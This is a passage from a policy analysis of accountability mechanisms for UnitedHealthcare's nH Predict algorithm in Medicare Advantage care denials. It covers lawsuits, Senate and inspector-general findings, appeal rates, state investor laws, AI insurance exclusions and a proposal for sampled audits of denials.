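UnitedHealthcare says it began using nH Predict in July 2019. A trial in December 2027 would come more than eight years after that, and about five and a half years after Lokken's coverage ended. Several plaintiffs were estates from the start of the suit or soon after. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace another plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate.

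In the earlier model, an indebted owner who expected to pay for harm after three years would keep full human review only if it bore at least 39 percent of that harm. After five and a half years, the figure is

0.2 × 1.25^5.5 ≈ 0.68, or 68 percent.

For the owner with little debt, it rises from 25 to about 31 percent. UnitedHealth is closer to this second owner, so the delay alone may not remove its incentive to be careful. It also has to pay lawyers and face bad publicity long before a verdict. But the sum at stake depends on whether the court certifies a class. If only the nine named plaintiffs can recover, even a generous award would be tiny next to the savings from tens of thousands of denials.

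### What the Senate and the inspector general found

Investigators can act without waiting for an injured patient to sue. In an October 2025 letter to UnitedHealthcare, Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025), asked whether company policy still barred AI from making final denials. He and the Republican Josh Hawley repeated the question in a longer letter in July 2026 (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). They also asked how many requests there were each year and how many employees, contractors and doctors reviewed them. Those figures would give a caseload per reviewer, which would help show whether the review is real. But neither senator chairs the subcommittee, and without the chairman's support they normally can't compel an answer.

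The July letter followed two reports by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) on decisions made by 19 insurers in June 2024. These insurers covered 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. UnitedHealthcare denied 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers denied 41 percent on average. The inspectors could not explain the gap. Large insurers may have received weaker requests, but the 19 insurers together reversed 43 percent of rehabilitation denials on appeal, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

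The inspectors also found that denial rates varied with who made the decision. The contractor naviHealth handled half of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent where insurers decided for themselves and 9 percent at other contractors, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). For-profit insurers denied 13 percent and nonprofit insurers 8 percent, LeadingAge reports. The gap between for-profit and nonprofit insurers is consistent with the idea that financial incentives matter, though the two groups may have different kinds of members.

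### Whether the insurers changed their conduct

The table compares the subcommittee's figures for 2022 with the inspectors' figures for June 2024. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives the 2024 rates for long-term acute care hospitals. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, gives Humana's rate for skilled nursing.

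| Share of requests denied | 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing facilities | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals | 71.4% | 66% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana, skilled nursing facilities | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| Humana, long-term acute care hospitals | 61.4% | 72% |

The senators wrote that the problem had "if anything, intensified". Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing more than doubled, which fits that claim, but UnitedHealthcare's denial rates fell for two of the three kinds of care. One month may not be typical of a year, and hospitals may have stopped sending requests they expected to be denied.

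These figures end in June 2024, four months before the Senate's October report, so they can't show how the insurers responded to it. They do cover a period after STAT's investigation and the first lawsuits. Medicare's regulators had also told insurers in February 2024 that a denial must be based on the individual patient's circumstances rather than on a larger data set. None of these actions had brought UnitedHealthcare's denials of skilled nursing below their 2022 level.

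The inspectors counted requests for admission, but the nH Predict lawsuit is mainly about insurers that approved a stay and then ended it early. A change in these rates would not show whether that practice had changed. The senators have asked how many notices ending coverage were sent, and how often a patient who won an appeal then received another notice.

CMS neither accepted nor rejected the inspectors' recommendation to collect data on each request, including the type of care and any contractor involved. In December 2024 it had proposed more detailed reporting and limits on insurers' use of AI, but it dropped both in April 2025. Publicity therefore depends on occasional investigations, the latest of which took two years to publish data on a single month.

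### How often patients appeal and win

An appeal is much faster than a lawsuit, and patients who appeal usually win. In June 2024, patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of denials for skilled nursing facilities. Insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed, and UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent. For every 1,000 requests, insurers denied about 120, reversed about 21 after appeals, and left 99 in place, including 98 that nobody had appealed.

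If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of the denials were wrong, but the number of wrong denials among those nobody challenged can't be determined from appeals. The widely quoted "90 percent error rate" of nH Predict also covers only challenged denials. Potter explains that it is the lawsuit's figure for the share of those denials that were reversed, and the suit alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

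Appeals help the people who make them but give an insurer little reason to decide correctly the first time. An insurer that loses an appeal typically has to pay only for the care it should have covered anyway. Using the earlier figures for traditional Medicare, refusing a nursing facility and paying for home visits instead might save about $12,700. If only 17 percent of wrongful denials were reversed, the insurer would keep that saving in the other 83 percent. To remove the gain, a regulator would have to fine it

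(0.83 ÷ 0.17) × $12,700 ≈ $62,000

for each reversal. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, so a lower fine might be enough. If half of all denials were wrong and every reversal was of a wrongful one, about a third of wrongful denials would be reversed, and the fine would be about $25,000.

### What public ratings can add

Public ratings can restrain cost-cutting even if no one complains, as long as customers use them to choose. Star ratings for nursing homes are still in use. They changed staffing, mainly on the measures that families could see, but their effect on patients' health is less clear.

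Members of Medicare Advantage plans have no comparable rating for denials of care after a hospital stay. Since 2026, insurers have had to publish their approval and denial rates, but they can combine the rates for all services. They would have to publish separate rates for each kind of care to reveal a rise like the one in UnitedHealthcare's denials of skilled nursing from 2019 to 2022. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, the 19 insurers denied 65 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals but only 12 percent for skilled nursing facilities.

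Insurers could improve a rating based on denials alone by approving care that patients don't need or by refusing to count some denials. A random check of whether denials were correct would be a better measure, and families would need to see the result before choosing a plan.

### State laws on investors' control

Some states have begun to regulate investors before any patient is harmed. Massachusetts passed such a law in January 2025, after the collapse of Steward Health Care, a hospital chain once owned by private equity that had sold its buildings and leased them back. The law gives the state's Health Policy Commission more power to review deals involving large investors and management companies. To address the separation of hospital property from operations, it bars new hospital licenses where a real estate investment trust owns the main campus, with an exception for existing arrangements.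 It also addresses owners' use of companies to shield themselves, by making investors liable if they know that a company they own has defrauded the state and don't report it. This liability covers false claims but not ordinary negligence.

Oregon's SB 951, signed in June 2025, limits management companies' control over medical practices. These companies may not set clinical staffing levels or decide how long a doctor spends with a patient. Hospitals are exempt, and many existing arrangements have until 2029 to comply. California's SB 351 took effect in January 2026 and bars private equity groups and hedge funds from deciding how many patients a doctor sees in a given period. A companion law requires investors to notify the state of certain deals.

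The rules on time come close to protecting genuine review, because they don't let the person who profits from speed decide how much time to allow. But they set no minimum, so doctors who own a practice can still hurry, and an investor can charge a practice so much in fees and rent that it can't afford to slow down. They also cover medical practices but not insurers' claims departments.

All these laws are still in force, but they are too recent for anyone to compare patients' outcomes. They allow a state to ask how much debt a buyer plans to add, and to impose conditions, before the purchase rather than waiting for a court to consider the debt after it has helped to cause an injury.

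### Insurance against AI errors

A deployer's insurer could also demand human review, since it pays when an error leads to a successful claim. Some insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. Software that only matches codes or applies a statistical forecast might fall outside Verisk's exclusions but not Berkley's.

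An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy deployer pay for more of the harm it causes. When a company has few assets, the exclusion mainly leaves victims with less compensation, because the company can't pay what the insurer no longer covers. Shavell proposed compulsory insurance for this second case.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay if a system performs much worse than it did in an initial test. Such policies give the insurer a reason to measure error rates, but the test covers only the software, not the person who checks it. Insurers do not appear to generally require human review as a condition of cover.

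An insurance condition requiring human review would help only if the insurer measured what share of errors the reviewers caught. A policy that simply required a reviewer would encourage quick sign-offs, just as a law with that requirement would. At each yearly renewal, the insurer could test reviewers with planted errors and charge more if they missed them, instead of waiting for a claim.

### Who has to act first

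| Mechanism | Still in force? | Do organizations comply in substance? | Better outcomes? | Who must act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence suits against nursing homes | Yes | Owners can shield assets | No clear improvement | Residents or families |
| nH Predict lawsuit | Two of seven claims | Undecided | Too early | Patients |
| Appeals | Yes | Insurers reverse most appealed denials of skilled nursing | For those who appeal | Patients or providers |
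| Nursing-home star ratings | Yes | Partly; owners favored the published measures | Mixed | CMS, then families |
| Senate and inspector-general inquiries | Depends on who holds office | CMS has not adopted the main proposals | No consistent change by June 2024 | Officials |
| State ownership laws | Yes | Too early | Too early | Investors, then the state |
| Insurance | Insurers may exclude AI | Depends on what they measure | Untested | Insurers |

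Lawsuits and appeals depend on patients to start them, often when they are least able to. Someone recovering from a broken leg has to understand the denial, collect records and perhaps pay for care in the meantime. Most patients don't appeal, so the organization bears only a small share of the harm, even when nearly everyone who appeals wins. Investigations and public ratings don't depend on patients to appeal or sue, but they increase that share only if customers leave, regulators impose fines or someone uses the findings in court, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case are trying to do.

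A regulator could check a random sample of denials every year and charge the insurer for the estimated total number of wrongful ones, which would combine the speed of an appeal with the reach of an inquiry. Medicare's auditors already use samples to estimate how much healthcare providers have overcharged. If 13 percent of 400 sampled denials were wrong, the rate inspectors found for 2019, an insurer with 10,000 denials would owe for about 1,300 patients, with a margin of error of roughly 330. It would pay within about a year, including for patients who never complained. In the model, an indebted owner charged for all the harm after one year has an x of 0.8, which is enough to make full human review worthwhile even when a second AI is available for five cents.
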